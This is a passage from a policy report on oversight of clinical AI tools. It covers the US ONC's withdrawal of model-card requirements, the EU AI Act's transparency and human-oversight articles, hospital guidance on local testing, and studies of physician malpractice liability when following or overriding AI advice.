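ONC is withdrawing these requirements through a later rule, HTI-5. The original proposal, summarized in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final version removes only 14, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it still eliminates the model cards and the duty to manage risks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28. The HTI-1 requirements therefore still apply in early December.

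Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for removing the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some objected that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software, oversee it and monitor safety. The Regulatory Review essay makes the same argument and adds that without a standard label, each hospital will have to investigate every algorithm.

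Both sides may be right about who reads the cards. TREWS users, too, had little time to explore the reasons behind an alert. But low use at the bedside is weak evidence of how useful a card is to a committee that consults it once before buying a tool and again when the tool's performance falls. To judge the cards' value, both ONC and the critics would need to know how often committees used them and whether they rejected or changed any tools as a result.

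A hospital can still use its contract to demand the information, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large health systems have more power to insist on this than independent hospitals, which are also less likely to test their models locally.

The FDA and ONC belong to the same government department, but their positions are hard to reconcile. In January, the FDA recommended that developers seeking an exemption describe their data and test results so that clinicians could review the software's advice. In October, ONC withdrew a requirement for much the same information, partly because clinicians rarely looked at it. If ONC is right about clinicians' behavior, an exempt tool may formally satisfy Criterion 4 even though few of its users look at the information provided.

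### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on developers and hospitals. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people.

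Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

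This oversight requirement is more demanding than a label, because a hospital that makes a nurse responsible for overseeing a system must also give her the authority to act. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, planted errors in the AI's advice lowered the scores even of doctors who had been trained in AI. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how much time a hospital must give them.

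The EU has also postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

### Local testing and monitoring

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-care group, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, ask suppliers how they tested a tool, check that the tool suits local patients, and monitor it once it is in use. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

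This guidance relies less on the bedside clinician to check the system. A committee can compare thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes, but hospitals still need clinicians to check too, because a committee can't catch an error about an individual patient as it happens. The guidance also asks hospitals to obtain information from suppliers shortly before the federal government stops requiring suppliers to provide it.

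### Blame for following and for overriding

Under American malpractice law, a clinician's liability for harm to a patient generally depends on whether she acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same situation. A doctor who followed wrong advice from software may have to explain why she didn't notice the mistake. If she overrode correct advice, the record may contain the software's warning.

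In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who received advice from an AI system. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four written scenarios in which the system recommended standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged a doctor less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead did not receive similarly lenient judgments.

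In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it. The figures for the cancer were 79% and 64%. Fewer participants blamed the radiologist for the brain bleed when they learned how often the AI's warnings were false.

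These results suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow a warning she believes is false. If only one in four warnings is right, as with TREWS, she might order three unnecessary sets of tests for each useful one. The results also suggest that doctors would benefit if their hospital measured and recorded the false-alarm rate, since it could help them explain a reasonable override.

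Neither experiment can predict a verdict, because participants read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and deliberate together. Many claims also settle before trial. All participants knew the patient had been harmed, which may have made the mistake look more obvious than it was. The comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than the percentages. Fears of liability like those of the trauma staff and Isabel users may change doctors' behavior even if the fears are mistaken.

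### What a signature can prove

There are good reasons to keep a clinician responsible for each decision. She can examine the patient and get information the software doesn't have. The patient can question her and refuse the treatment. If nobody were responsible, the hospital and the supplier could blame each other for a fault, and both might have little reason to correct it.

A doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor caught the system's errors. In the discharge-paper trial, doctors approved drafts that still contained most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019). Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If a hospital gives a doctor thirty seconds to approve a recommendation that takes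 five minutes to check, it makes the doctor responsible without making the decision safer.

Records of what reviewers changed are better evidence that they checked than their signatures are. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they reversed 58% of the cases it had not approved (22 of every 38). The reviewers were doing more than signing, though these figures don't show whether their reversals were correct.

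A low reversal rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software was accurate or that nobody was checking. As with override rates, a hospital would have to review a sample of the approved cases to find out which.
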